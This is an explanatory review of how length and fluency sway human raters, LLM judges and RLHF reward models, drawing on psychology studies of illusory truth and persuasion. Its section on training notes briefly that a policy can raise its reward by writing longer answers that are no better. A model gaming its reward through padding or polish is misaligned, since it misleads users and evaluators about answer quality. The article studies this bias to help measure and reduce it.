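# How Fluency and Length Bias Human and Learned Preference Judgments

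## Preference labels, reward models and when a surface feature counts as a bias

Length bias and fluency effects are tendencies to judge a text by its form. People often favour text that is longer, smoother to read or more confident in tone, even when its content is no better. Psychologists have studied these tendencies for decades, and they now also matter to AI developers, who train language models using people's judgments of which of two answers is better. A *surface feature* is a property of an answer's form, such as its length, list formatting, jargon or confident tone. If a surface feature sways those judgments, the model trained on them can learn the same preference.

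Preferring answers for a surface feature such as length is not always a mistake. Longer answers are often better, so a reader who prefers them may be right more often than not. Distinguishing bias from good judgment requires an exact definition, and it helps to know first how a choice becomes training data.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks how to get limescale out of a kettle, and a language model writes two answers, A and B. A *rater*, a person who judges or compares texts, reads both and picks A. The record of that pick is a *preference label*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference labels are not ground truth in the way answers in a mathematics dataset are. Raters work under instructions and time pressure, the question may be ambiguous, and reasonable people may disagree.

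Developers use a large collection of labels to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. In the usual construction, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, they take an existing language model, remove its final layer and add one that outputs a single number. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to choices:

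P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability (*Users as Annotators*, 2025). If A scores 1.24 and B scores 1.00, the gap is 0.24, e^(−0.24) is about 0.79, and 1/1.79 is about 0.56, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose A 56% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

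The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer about kettles would not change any prediction, so if an answer about kettles scores 5 and an answer about tax law scores 3, we can't tell from those scores which is better.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the labels by lowering the average loss over all of them. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for each label as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If A scores 0.24 higher than B, the loss is 0.58 if the rater chose A and 0.82 if the rater chose B. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, lowering the average loss moves the predicted win rates towards the win rates in the data.

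Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally good answers and pick the longer one 56% of the time. The formula fits those labels when the longer answer scores ln(56/44), or about 0.24, above the shorter one. The reward model then adds about 0.24 for length, and the labels alone can't show whether that margin comes from length or from better advice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many reward functions explain the same preference data, so a feature with no bearing on quality can look exactly like one that matters.

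The last stage trains the *policy*, the language model whose answers users will read. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Bu and colleagues define the quantity to maximise as the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. A larger β penalises drift more. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters supply only the labels, and the policy is then trained on scores from a model that, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, approximates human preferences and not the true reward, which nobody observes. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the policy can gain by writing more, and training can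 considerably enlarge a small preference for length.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model, so the reward is implicit in the policy's own probabilities. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to choose the better of two answers in place of a human rater. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that its choices then reflect any blind spots and stylistic leanings it has.

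### Two meanings of fluency

Length is easy to count, but fluency is harder to define, partly because two fields use the word for different things. *Text fluency* is how smooth and grammatical a text is, which an editor could assess without asking readers how the reading felt. *Processing fluency* is a reader's experience of how easy a statement is to take in.

*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz et al., 2021) reviews the known causes of processing fluency. Some are features of the material, such as the print font, the contrast between letters and page, or the coherence of the message. Others depend on the reader, such as background knowledge, native language, or lack of sleep. Furrowing one's brow also makes a task feel harder. These causes all produce much the same feeling, so a reader often cannot tell which one is responsible.

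Text fluency is thus one of many causes of easy reading, and a text can have one without the other. A polished paragraph on how acetic acid dissolves calcium carbonate has high text fluency, but someone who last studied chemistry at school may struggle to read it. Almost anyone immediately understands "Vinegar in, boil, wait, rinse", though it is hardly a sentence.

The review also reports that processing fluency influences people more when it varies from one item to the next than when each person sees only easy or only difficult material. A rater comparing two answers side by side is in the first situation, so fluency may well affect comparisons more than ratings of single answers. However, the experiments behind this finding come from general psychology, not from the labelling of AI answers.

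### When a rule of thumb is reasonable

Relying on ease or length is a heuristic. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as efficient cognitive processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information. They hold that how well a heuristic works is an empirical matter, whereas the older view in psychology was that ignoring information must reduce accuracy. The *length heuristic* is the rule that a longer message, or one with more arguments, is stronger. It is useful to the extent that length correlates with quality in the rater's environment, so its usefulness varies between environments.

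An LLM judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how often the more informative answer is also the correct one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined judges that compare two answers about a picture. In one benchmark, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the pairs. A judge that never looked at the picture and always chose the more informative answer would have been right about 68% of the time, and the actual judges scored above 65%. When the researchers resampled the pairs so that the more informative answer was wrong in half of them, the same judges' accuracy dropped to slightly above chance.

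Processing fluency has a similar defence. Reber and Unkelbach (2010) analysed it with Bayes' theorem in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*. Statements that people have met before are easier to process, so ease is a reliable sign of truth if most of the statements a person has met are true. The argument depends on that condition, and on the ease coming from earlier encounters rather than from a clear font. Schwarz and co-authors find that people are poor at telling such sources apart unless something draws their attention to the incidental source.

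*Truth feels easy* reports experiments in which people found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false, but the difference vanished when they did not know which were true. Because ease went with what people already believed, a rater who does not know whether vinegar harms a kettle's heating element may get little help from how easily the sentence reads.

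### Length bias and three test cases

*Length bias* is a preference for the longer of two answers when both are equally good for the reader. In the formula above, if A is longer than B and exactly as good, an unbiased set of raters picks A half the time, so a probability of picking A above one half is length bias.

Published definitions of length bias mostly agree but differ on borderline cases. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, describe it as higher scores for longer responses "even when they are no more informative than shorter ones". *BiasReducer* (2026) also counts a preference for shorter responses as length bias, and treats verbosity, the preference for needlessly detailed or repetitive text, as a separate bias.

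Because the definition requires equal quality, a preference for longer answers is not enough to show bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on one set of questions, LLM judges ranked medical answers 1.31 places higher for each doubling of length. This estimate compares answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and controls for which model wrote them. The association is large, but a medical answer twice as long may also cover twice as many of the things a patient needs to know, so the association alone can't establish whether the judges favored the length or the added content.

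A correct 60-word answer about the kettle can be padded to 180 words by praising the question, saying everything twice and closing with good wishes. The reader learns nothing more, and the answer takes three times as long to read. If raters prefer the padded version, this is a clear case of length bias, since that version is if anything slightly worse.

To test for length bias, researchers build pairs of responses that differ in length but not in meaning. Kim and colleagues do this by inserting filler and redundant sentences. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to about 477. They then checked how often reward models scored each version above an incorrect solution of ordinary length. An older reward model favoured the long versions. Several newer ones,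 whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised them, so that a short wrong solution could beat a long correct one. A test for length bias therefore has to check whether a model penalises length as well as whether it favours it.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) repeated an answer three times in a row and had GPT-4 compare the result with the original. The repeated version lost more often than it won, so word count alone does not explain GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

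Now suppose the longer answer also tells the reader to unplug the kettle first and, at the end, to boil and discard a kettleful of fresh water so that the tea does not taste of vinegar. A reader who has never descaled a kettle needs both steps. Preferring the longer answer is not a bias here, because the definition requires the two answers to be equally good, and the rater is responding to quality, which in this case rises with length.

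This depends on the reader and the question. The same two steps are clutter to someone who descales a kettle every month, and a rater who picks the longer answer on that person's behalf may be wrong. Bu and colleagues distinguish length-sensitive queries, such as a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, from length-neutral ones, such as what gives garlic its spice. The distinction is sound, but they sorted their data by whether the chosen answer was longer or shorter than the rejected one. A pair in which a rater fell for padding would therefore be classed as length-sensitive, as though the reader had needed the extra words.

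The mathematics test of Fein and colleagues avoids most of this difficulty. A child might well learn more from the 477-word solution than from the 171-word one, so a preference between them would prove little, but no child is better off with a wrong solution of either length. The researchers therefore ask only that length not affect the reward when correctness is fixed.

Some answers need extra steps, so length cannot be declared irrelevant in every case. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all other features are fixed. Length generally does not meet this definition, because part of its connection with quality comes from real comprehensiveness. Other parts come from hedging, flattery or the tendency to write more when unsure. Whether a preference for length counts as a bias therefore depends on the particular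 answers being compared and who is reading them.

**Unverified claims.** Finally, suppose the longer answer adds that limescale raises a kettle's electricity use by a tenth and that vinegar voids the warranty on certain brands. The rater has two minutes, cannot check either claim, and chooses the longer answer. If the claims are true and useful, that answer is better and the rater chose well. If they are true but irrelevant, they are padding. If they are false, the longer answer is worse and the rater has rewarded an error. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, a win for the longer answer is acceptable when its content is better and points to length bias when its content is the same or worse. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing whether the added content makes the answer better, which nobody in this situation knows.

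If nine in ten of the additions that make answers longer are correct and helpful, preferring the longer answer is a good policy that will sometimes fail, so a single failure doesn't show that the rater is biased. The preference becomes a bias when it stays just as strong even though the additions are mostly wrong or useless. Detecting this requires many pairs of answers whose claims someone has checked.

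Some of the experimental evidence is uncertain in the same way. Hu and colleagues divide judged quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length. In their tests, GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary ones to concise ones. They measured information mass by conditional entropy, which does not capture whether the information is true. GPT-4 may have preferred useful detail or detail that only looked useful, and the win rates are compatible with both. Someone auditing labels can either check the longer answer's extra claims or leave the pair unclassified, because calling the result length bias just because the longer answer won would assume that those claims were worthless.

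## Why statements that are easy to process seem truer

A rater who can't check whether limescale raises a kettle's electricity use by a tenth will still have some sense of how believable the claim is. Psychologists have studied judgments like this since the 1970s by asking people whether obscure trivia statements are true. Their best-established finding is that people believe a statement more when they have come across it before. The usual explanation is that a second reading takes less effort than the first, and people take the ease as a sign of truth. If so, smooth prose should also seem more credible because it is easy to read, but there is much less evidence for this.

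### The repetition experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave students 60 plausible statements about politics, sport, the arts and other subjects. Few students were likely to know whether the statements were true. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give as examples the true statement that lithium is the lightest metal and the false statement that the capybara, a rodent, is the largest marsupial.

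In three sessions, each two weeks apart, the students rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false. Some statements appeared in every session and others in only one. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change. Psychologists now call this the *illusory truth effect*.

Most later experiments have two phases. In the exposure phase, participants read a list of statements, often while doing something unrelated. In the test phase, which may follow immediately or weeks later, they rate the truth of the old statements mixed with new ones. The size of the effect is the average rating of the old statements minus that of the new ones.

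In their first experiment, Hassan and Barber showed 51 people 50 trivia statements, each between one and nine times, and asked only how interesting each one was. A week later, the same people rated the truth of those 50 statements and 50 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. They rated the old statements truer, at 4.49 on average compared with 3.76 for the new ones. Statements that were old for one participant were new for another, so differences in plausibility could not explain the result. Perceived truth kept rising with the number of repetitions, even in a second experiment where some statements appeared 27 times, but each repetition added less than the one before, and the largest gain came from the second encounter.

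### How large the effect is and what changes it

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a g of 0.37 means that a randomly picked repeated statement is rated truer than a randomly picked new one about 60% of the time.

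That estimate of 0.37 already includes a correction for publication bias. Less precise studies tended to report larger effects, as you would expect if small studies with null results often went unpublished. The correction uses this pattern to estimate what a very precise study would find. Ye and colleagues warn that it becomes less accurate when studies differ a lot from one another, as these do. They also had to fill in missing statistics for many of the older papers, and the estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how they did so. The effect is clearly real, but the estimate is an average over very different experiments.

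Some of those differences matter for designing a judging task. The figures below are the averages that Ye and colleagues report for groups of studies.

| Condition | Average effect (g) | 95% interval | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged truth at first exposure | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Did an unrelated task at first exposure | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Read or listened passively at first exposure | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
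| Warning before first exposure | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 | 163 |
| No warning before first exposure | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 41 |
| Warning before the test | 0.38 | 0.27 to 0.48 | 66 |
| No warning before the test | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.49 | 41 |
| Cue at first exposure that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| No cue about truth at first exposure | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |

The most useful pattern, in the first three rows, is that repetition did little to raise later truth ratings when people had judged a statement's truth on first meeting it. The difference remained when Ye and colleagues held other features of the studies constant: judging truth first lowered the effect of repetition by 0.32 compared with an unrelated task, and by 0.46 compared with passive reading. One likely reason is that the question prompts people to recall what they know about the subject, so they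 rely less on how easily the statement reads. The protection seems to fade after about two days, but that would matter little to a rater who decides within minutes. A truth check before the preference question is therefore worth trying, though these studies tested whether it reduces the influence of repetition, not of smooth wording.

Warning participants that some statements might be false did not reliably change the effect, whether the warning came before first exposure or before the test. This null result is weaker than it looks, because the original papers often left unclear whether participants were warned at first exposure (162 of the 366 effect sizes) or at the test (259). People rating truth also already know that some statements may be false, so a warning may tell them nothing new. Ye and colleagues mention one earlier study in which warnings did reduce the effect, but only when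 they were given at first exposure and participants were told simply to read the statements.

Information about a particular statement had a much larger effect than a general warning. When participants learned that a statement was false or doubtful, they later rated it, on average, as less true than statements they had never seen. The type of information seems to matter, since feedback at the end of the exposure phase had a very large effect (g = −1.12), while a simple label such as "disputed" did not reliably push ratings below those of new statements (g = 0.04). But these estimates come from only seven and five effect sizes, respectively.

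Repetition raised belief in false statements (0.33) about as much as in true ones (0.46), and the difference could easily be chance. Giving people longer to answer during the test made no clear difference to this effect, which persists when researchers pay participants for accuracy. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which the effect also appeared for statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. Developers who hire expert raters therefore can't assume that expertise removes the effect.

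### Why repetition might work

According to the *processing fluency account*, people find a repeated statement easier to process and take that ease as evidence that it is true. One explanation is that easy statements feel familiar, so people assume they have heard the claim before and that it is therefore probably right. Another is that people have learned from experience that statements that are easy to process tend to be true.

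Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, tried to teach people to link ease with falsehood, to test whether the usual link with truth is learned. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) describes his procedure. Participants first classified easy statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", as true or false, with feedback on each answer. The true statements always appeared in pale, low-contrast colours and the false ones in high-contrast colours that were easier to see. Participants then judged, without feedback, statements whose answers they were unlikely to know, such as whether Methuselah was Noah's grandfather. They now judged the pale statements true more often than the high-contrast ones.

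In another experiment, Unkelbach gave people the same training with colour and then tested them on repeated and new statements. They applied what they had learned to repetition and judged new statements truer than repeated ones. This suggests that ease from clear print and ease from repetition feel alike, and that how people interpret the feeling depends on what they have learned.

Silva and colleagues challenged the idea that ease from repetition and ease from colour contrast are interchangeable. They expected the link between repetition and truth to be harder to unlearn, because it has some basis in everyday life. People mostly say what they believe, and a fact has one true version but many possible false ones, so any given false version should turn up less often. Colour contrast has no such connection with truth. Participants did unlearn the link less readily when trained with repetition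 than with contrast. In a second experiment, the researchers trained participants with contrast, then tested them with contrast and repetition varied independently. This time the reversal did not carry over to repetition. People can apparently tell the two sources of ease apart when the situation lets them compare the two.

Unkelbach and his colleague Rom proposed the *referential theory*, which puts more weight on memory. A statement refers to several things, and a reader already has some connections between them in memory. "Student" and "teacher" are closely linked, while "sailor" and "secretary" are not. Reading a statement strengthens the links between its ideas, so the statement fits better with the reader's memory the next time. On this theory, the better fit makes the statement seem true and easier to process. The theory is compatible with the fluency account but has different implications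 for prose style, because an elegant sentence may be easy to read without linking its ideas any more firmly in the reader's memory.

Silva, Garcia-Marques and Reber (2017) found that statements seemed truer on a second encounter whether they were repeated verbatim or paraphrased. In the meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.63 for paraphrased repetitions and 0.36 for verbatim ones, but the difference is not reliable because only 16 effect sizes involved paraphrase. Both theories can explain why paraphrased repetition works, because an idea can become easier to grasp even when its wording changes. Ye and colleagues say their results don't show which theory is right, because they chose which features to compare mainly for practical reasons.

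A simpler possibility is that easy reading is pleasant and people believe what makes them feel good. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011), in *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect*, tested this with positive and negative versions of invented claims, such as that over 100 people a year succeed in climbing a certain mountain, or that over 100 die climbing it. Repetition raised belief in both versions about equally.

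In the same experiment, participants judged repeated statements differently depending on what they had been told about them. Before the test, the researchers told some participants that every statement from the first phase was false, and told the others nothing about the statements' truth. Participants who were told nothing judged about 74% of the old neutral statements true and about 39% of the new ones. Those told that the old statements were false judged only about 17% of them true, and 58% of the new ones. Participants also responded faster to old statements than to new ones, so a quick response could accompany disbelief as well as belief.

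The effect of repetition also depends on what people are asked to judge. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repeated information seems more true when people judge truth and more fake when they judge fakeness. Raters of AI answers usually decide which answer is better, which is a different question. Ease of processing might influence that choice by making an answer seem truer, or because readers prefer an answer that takes less work to read. An experiment on trivia statements can't separate these two explanations.

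### Does ease on its own make statements seem true?

Repeating a claim makes it easier to read but also leaves people with a memory of it, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of ease have to vary it without repetition. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) did this by varying the colour of text on a white background. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which were easy to see, and others in paler colours that were harder to read. Participants judged the pale statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clear ones significantly more often.

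Silva and colleagues report a small effect of d = 0.13, where d, like g, measures a difference in standard deviations. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, this corresponds to winning about 54% of random pairings. Later results with colour contrast or other changes to legibility varied widely. Silva and colleagues list one study with an effect of 0.12, which appeared only in combination with another factor, one with an effect of 0.51, and an experiment by Unkelbach with effects between 1.09 and 1.65.

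*Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) followed up a 2008 experiment in which statements seemed truer when clear text came as a surprise after a run of pale text. In two new online studies, one of them preregistered, neither the colour contrast nor the surprise affected truth judgments. Aktepe and Heck then combined their data with the published studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

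The null result is informative because participants did read the high-contrast statements faster, but their judgments of truth did not change. Ease of reading also varied from one statement to the next, which should have strengthened its influence on those judgments. Repetition experiments don't settle whether such variation matters, since only five of the effect sizes in the meta-analysis come from studies in which each person judged only old or only new statements.

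The evidence does not show that visual ease affects judgments of truth less than ease of meaning does. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) for the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, a reviewer agrees that colour contrast has had smaller effects than repetition, but points out that a fair comparison requires first checking that the two kinds of ease feel equally easy. Seeing an unfamiliar fact a second time may save a reader much more effort than a slight change of colour.

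### Rhyme, concrete verbs and long words

Studies that change the wording of a text are closer to the rater's situation than studies of coloured letters. The best known concern rhyme. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) collected 30 rhyming aphorisms that students did not know, such as "Woes unite foes", and replaced one rhyming word in each with a synonym, as in "Woes unite enemies". Sixty students each saw ten aphorisms with the rhyme and twenty without, and rated how accurately they described human behaviour on a nine-point scale. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38, and the two kinds of altered version averaged 5.15 and 5.33. When asked whether rhyming aphorisms are more accurate than others, all 60 students said no.

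The students also rated how easily they understood each saying, and these ratings did not differ between versions. The rhyming ones averaged 7.06, and the others 6.83 and 7.11. So if rhyme works through ease, readers don't report that ease when asked how easily they understood. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh first suggested that people treat beauty as a sign of truth. A year later, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* found the advantage of rhyme again and attributed it to processing fluency, in a sentence quoted by Sutton (2023) in *rhyme as reason effect in psychology*. The ratings from 1999 leave both explanations open. Some of the replacements also made the wording awkward as well as removing the rhyme. "Great spenders are bad loaners" is odd English, and readers may rate it lower for that reason.

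In the later study, the researchers told one group to judge the claims and not their poetic form. According to an account from Colby College, this group rated the rhyming sayings as markedly less accurate than the group without the instruction did. So people can partly separate form from content when someone points out the difference, at least when the form is as obvious as a rhyme, which is easier to notice than smooth prose.

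The effect of a subtler change in wording failed to replicate. In a study of 46 people, Hansen and Wänke (2010) reported that trivia seemed truer when it had a concrete verb, with an effect of 0.48. For example, participants were more inclined to believe that Dickens "wrote" a certain play than that the play "is by" Dickens. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the study with translated versions of the original materials and advice from one of the original researchers. They found effects of 0.08 among 246 participants in person and 0.11 among 220 online. Both confidence intervals include zero, and both lie mostly or entirely below 0.2.

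This is a good test of whether a small change of phrasing alters belief when the claim stays the same, but a less direct test of fluency, because Henderson and colleagues matched the two versions closely in length and in how common their words were. The concrete sentence may have been more vivid without being much easier to read.

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, made texts harder to read and asked what people thought of the writer. In his first experiment, he replaced every noun, verb and adjective in extracts from six personal statements for graduate school with the longest suitable synonym in a thesaurus, and in a milder version he replaced only every third such word. Seventy-one students each read one extract and decided whether to admit the applicant. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance),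 the originals averaged 0.67, the milder versions −0.17 and the full versions −2.1. Readers who found the text harder tended to give lower ratings, and controlling for how difficult they found it greatly weakened the link between long words and rejection.

Replacing words by rule can also easily make an essay worse, so the students may have been right to reject it. Oppenheimer recognised this problem and tried two other methods. He compared two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, and students rated the author as more intelligent when they read the simpler one, whether or not they knew who had written it. He also simplified an unusually wordy sociology dissertation abstract. Readers of the simplified version rated its author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, against 4.26 for the original.

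The statistical support is weaker than Oppenheimer's reporting implies. He reports F(2, 70) = 2.46 and p < 0.05 for the admissions experiment, but that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.09. On a standard two-sided test, the Descartes result has a p of about 0.06, and the dissertation result has a p of almost exactly 0.05. All three results point in the same direction, which adds some support, but none is strong evidence by itself.

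These experiments also measured opinions of an author rather than belief in a claim, but they are still relevant to jargon, a surface feature that might be expected to impress raters. If only ease of reading mattered, needless jargon would make raters think less of an answer. Yet in Oppenheimer's poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86% said that they had used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. Jargon makes a text harder to read but may also suggest expertise, and which effect is stronger could depend on the reader and the subject.

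His last two experiments dealt with legibility. People thought less of the author when the text was in a hard-to-read font. But when the reading difficulty had an obvious and irrelevant cause, they overcorrected and thought more of the author. Drawing raters' attention to presentation could therefore replace one bias with its opposite.

### What carries over to well-written answers

The findings on repetition apply only weakly to well-written prose. Unlike polishing a sentence, which changes only how it reads, repeating a claim changes what a reader remembers about it. The effect of repetition also persists when the claim is paraphrased, so it seems to depend on the claim rather than a particular wording. The studies that vary ease or wording without repetition give small, mixed or null results, except for those on rhyme and some older experiments on colour. The 0.37 from the meta-analysis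 is therefore not an estimate of how much good style adds to belief.

The materials also differ. A trivia statement is one sentence long, and participants usually have no way to judge it except by how it strikes them. An AI answer may run to several paragraphs, so a rater can go beyond ease and look for contradictions, missing steps or claims that don't fit what they know. But a long answer on an unfamiliar subject also contains many claims the rater can't check, and for those the rater is in much the same position as a student wondering about Osorno.

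A preference for smoother answers, like a preference for longer ones, is not always a bias. It becomes a problem when easy wording leads a rater to accept a false claim or to think an answer contains more than it does.

A small effect could still matter in training. Suppose raters choose the more polished of two equally good answers 54% of the time, the rate that corresponds to Reber and Schwarz's result. Polish would then add about 0.16 to the reward model's score, compared with 0.24 for length in the earlier example. The 54% rate is based on ratings of trivia, so experiments with AI answers are needed to determine whether raters of those answers show a preference of this size.

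The repetition findings apply more directly when raters see the same claim again. Someone who reads forty answers from one policy may see the same false statement about vinegar in a dozen of them, each time in slightly different words. The evidence on paraphrase suggests that this could make the statement more believable, with the largest gain at the second encounter. Repeating a claim within a single answer is less likely to increase belief. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which the same sentence appeared up to seven times in one newspaper article. Repetition made the claim seem truer, but readers also took it as an attempt to persuade them, which reduced their belief.

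## Why longer and more detailed statements seem stronger

Readers can see at a glance that one answer is three times as long as another, though they may not notice that it is more smoothly written. They also have some reason to care about length, because a longer text has room for more arguments and facts. Psychologists have tested how much length persuades people by varying the number of arguments in a message, or spreading the same arguments over more words, and measuring how much readers change their minds. Longer messages tend to be more convincing, mainly to readers who know little about the subject or have little at stake. Readers who know and care more examine the content more closely, and extra material can then make the message less convincing.

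### Careful and heuristic reading

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished two ways of deciding whether to accept a message. In *systematic processing*, readers judge whether the arguments support the conclusion. In *heuristic processing*, they save effort by applying a simple rule to something easy to notice, such as who is speaking. One of Chaiken's examples is the rule that people generally agree with people they like. Such rules are quick but cause more mistakes, so Chaiken expected people to read systematically when being right matters to them and heuristically when it doesn't.

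The length heuristic is the rule that length implies strength. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) suggest in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* that people may learn this rule if the strong messages they have met were usually longer and more detailed than the weak ones.

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) sets out a similar theory. Readers on the *central route* weigh the arguments against what they already know. Readers on the *peripheral route* rely on cues such as an attractive speaker, an expert source or the number of arguments. Readers need both motivation and ability to take the central route. Petty and Cacioppo compare the two routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and checks each option against what he remembers. The other doesn't know the material, so even if he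 thinks hard, he has to rely on rules about exams in general, such as that "a" is seldom the right answer.

Many raters, like a student who hasn't studied, lack the knowledge to judge the answers they are given. Pay and clear instructions can motivate a rater to pick the better of two answers about tax law, but the rater still needs to know tax law to tell which one is better.

The theory also holds that opinions formed by the peripheral route fade sooner. In one of Chaiken's experiments, readers with little at stake moved towards a likable speaker's view, but about ten days later more than a third of that shift had disappeared. Such fading does not remove the peripheral influence from preference labels, because raters record their choices within minutes and never revisit them.

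Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, dispute that there are two routes. They argue that readers treat both arguments and cues as evidence for a conclusion, and use whatever evidence they can take in with the effort they are willing to make. On this view, people who aren't trying hard rely on length because it is easier to take in than an argument. A careful reader could also rely on length if it seemed relevant and the arguments were hard to follow.

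### Three arguments or nine

The best-known test of the length heuristic is Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment, published as *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*. Undergraduates read a message in favour of a new exam required for graduation, with either three or nine arguments that were all strong or all weak. The researchers also varied how much the issue affected the reader. *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the study, reports that some students were told the exam would start the following year, and others that it would start in ten years, long after they had left. The researchers had tested the arguments beforehand to check that the weak ones were no harder to understand than the strong ones. After reading, the students rated the exam on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

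As Catapano (2023) describes the results in *15 reasons you should read this article!*, nine arguments were more persuasive than three among students whom the exam would not affect, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Among students who might have to take the exam, nine strong arguments were more persuasive than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments were less persuasive than three weak ones.

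The finding about weak arguments is the best evidence for a length heuristic. Six additional strong arguments are a good reason to favour the exam more, so they should persuade careful and careless readers alike. But students who were persuaded by six additional weak arguments had little reason to be, and had probably counted the arguments or noticed the amount of text without weighing what it said.

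Chaiken's earlier experiment seems to show the reverse. She had students read an interview in which a university administrator gave either two or six arguments that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night, or that the university should switch to three terms a year. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it, while others expected to discuss a different topic. Among students who expected to discuss the same topic, six arguments shifted opinion by about 3.0 points on a 15-point scale, and two arguments by about 1.3. Among the others, the shifts were about 2.3 and 1.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chaiken concluded that the number of arguments matters to careful readers, whereas Petty and Cacioppo found that it also matters to careless ones.

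The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Six arguments were more persuasive than two in both of Chaiken's groups, and the difference between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The administrator in her experiment had also either praised or insulted undergraduates at the start of the interview. Students with little at stake responded to that, which may have reduced the effect of the number of arguments on them. An extra argument also adds both content and length, so an experiment that varies only the number of arguments can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the amount of text. Petty and Cacioppo's weak arguments are useful for this reason.

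*The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that "argument quality" in these studies mixes the strength of an argument with whether the consequences it mentions are good or bad. Wood and colleagues used materials of the same type. In one of their weak arguments for relaxing environmental protection, the speaker said that the country needed coal to solve the energy crisis, even though burning it would make the air worse. A reader could reject this simply because dirty air is unpleasant, without finding any fault in the reasoning. So when involved readers turn against nine weak arguments, they may be reacting to unattractive consequences rather than poor logic. This objection doesn't affect the result for uninvolved readers, who were more persuaded by nine arguments whether the arguments were strong or weak.

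### The same arguments in more words

In an experiment with 120 psychology students, Wood and colleagues kept the arguments the same and varied only the number of words. At a first session, the students had two minutes to list their beliefs about preserving the environment and two more to list things they had done about it. The researchers then divided the students into three groups of about 40 by the total number of entries each had listed.

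One or two weeks later, each student read an interview in which a biology student gave three arguments against preservation. The arguments were either strong or weak, and either long (averaging about 160 words) or short (averaging fewer than 85). The long versions were wordier and more detailed but made essentially the same points, and other students in a pretest had judged the two versions similar in strength.

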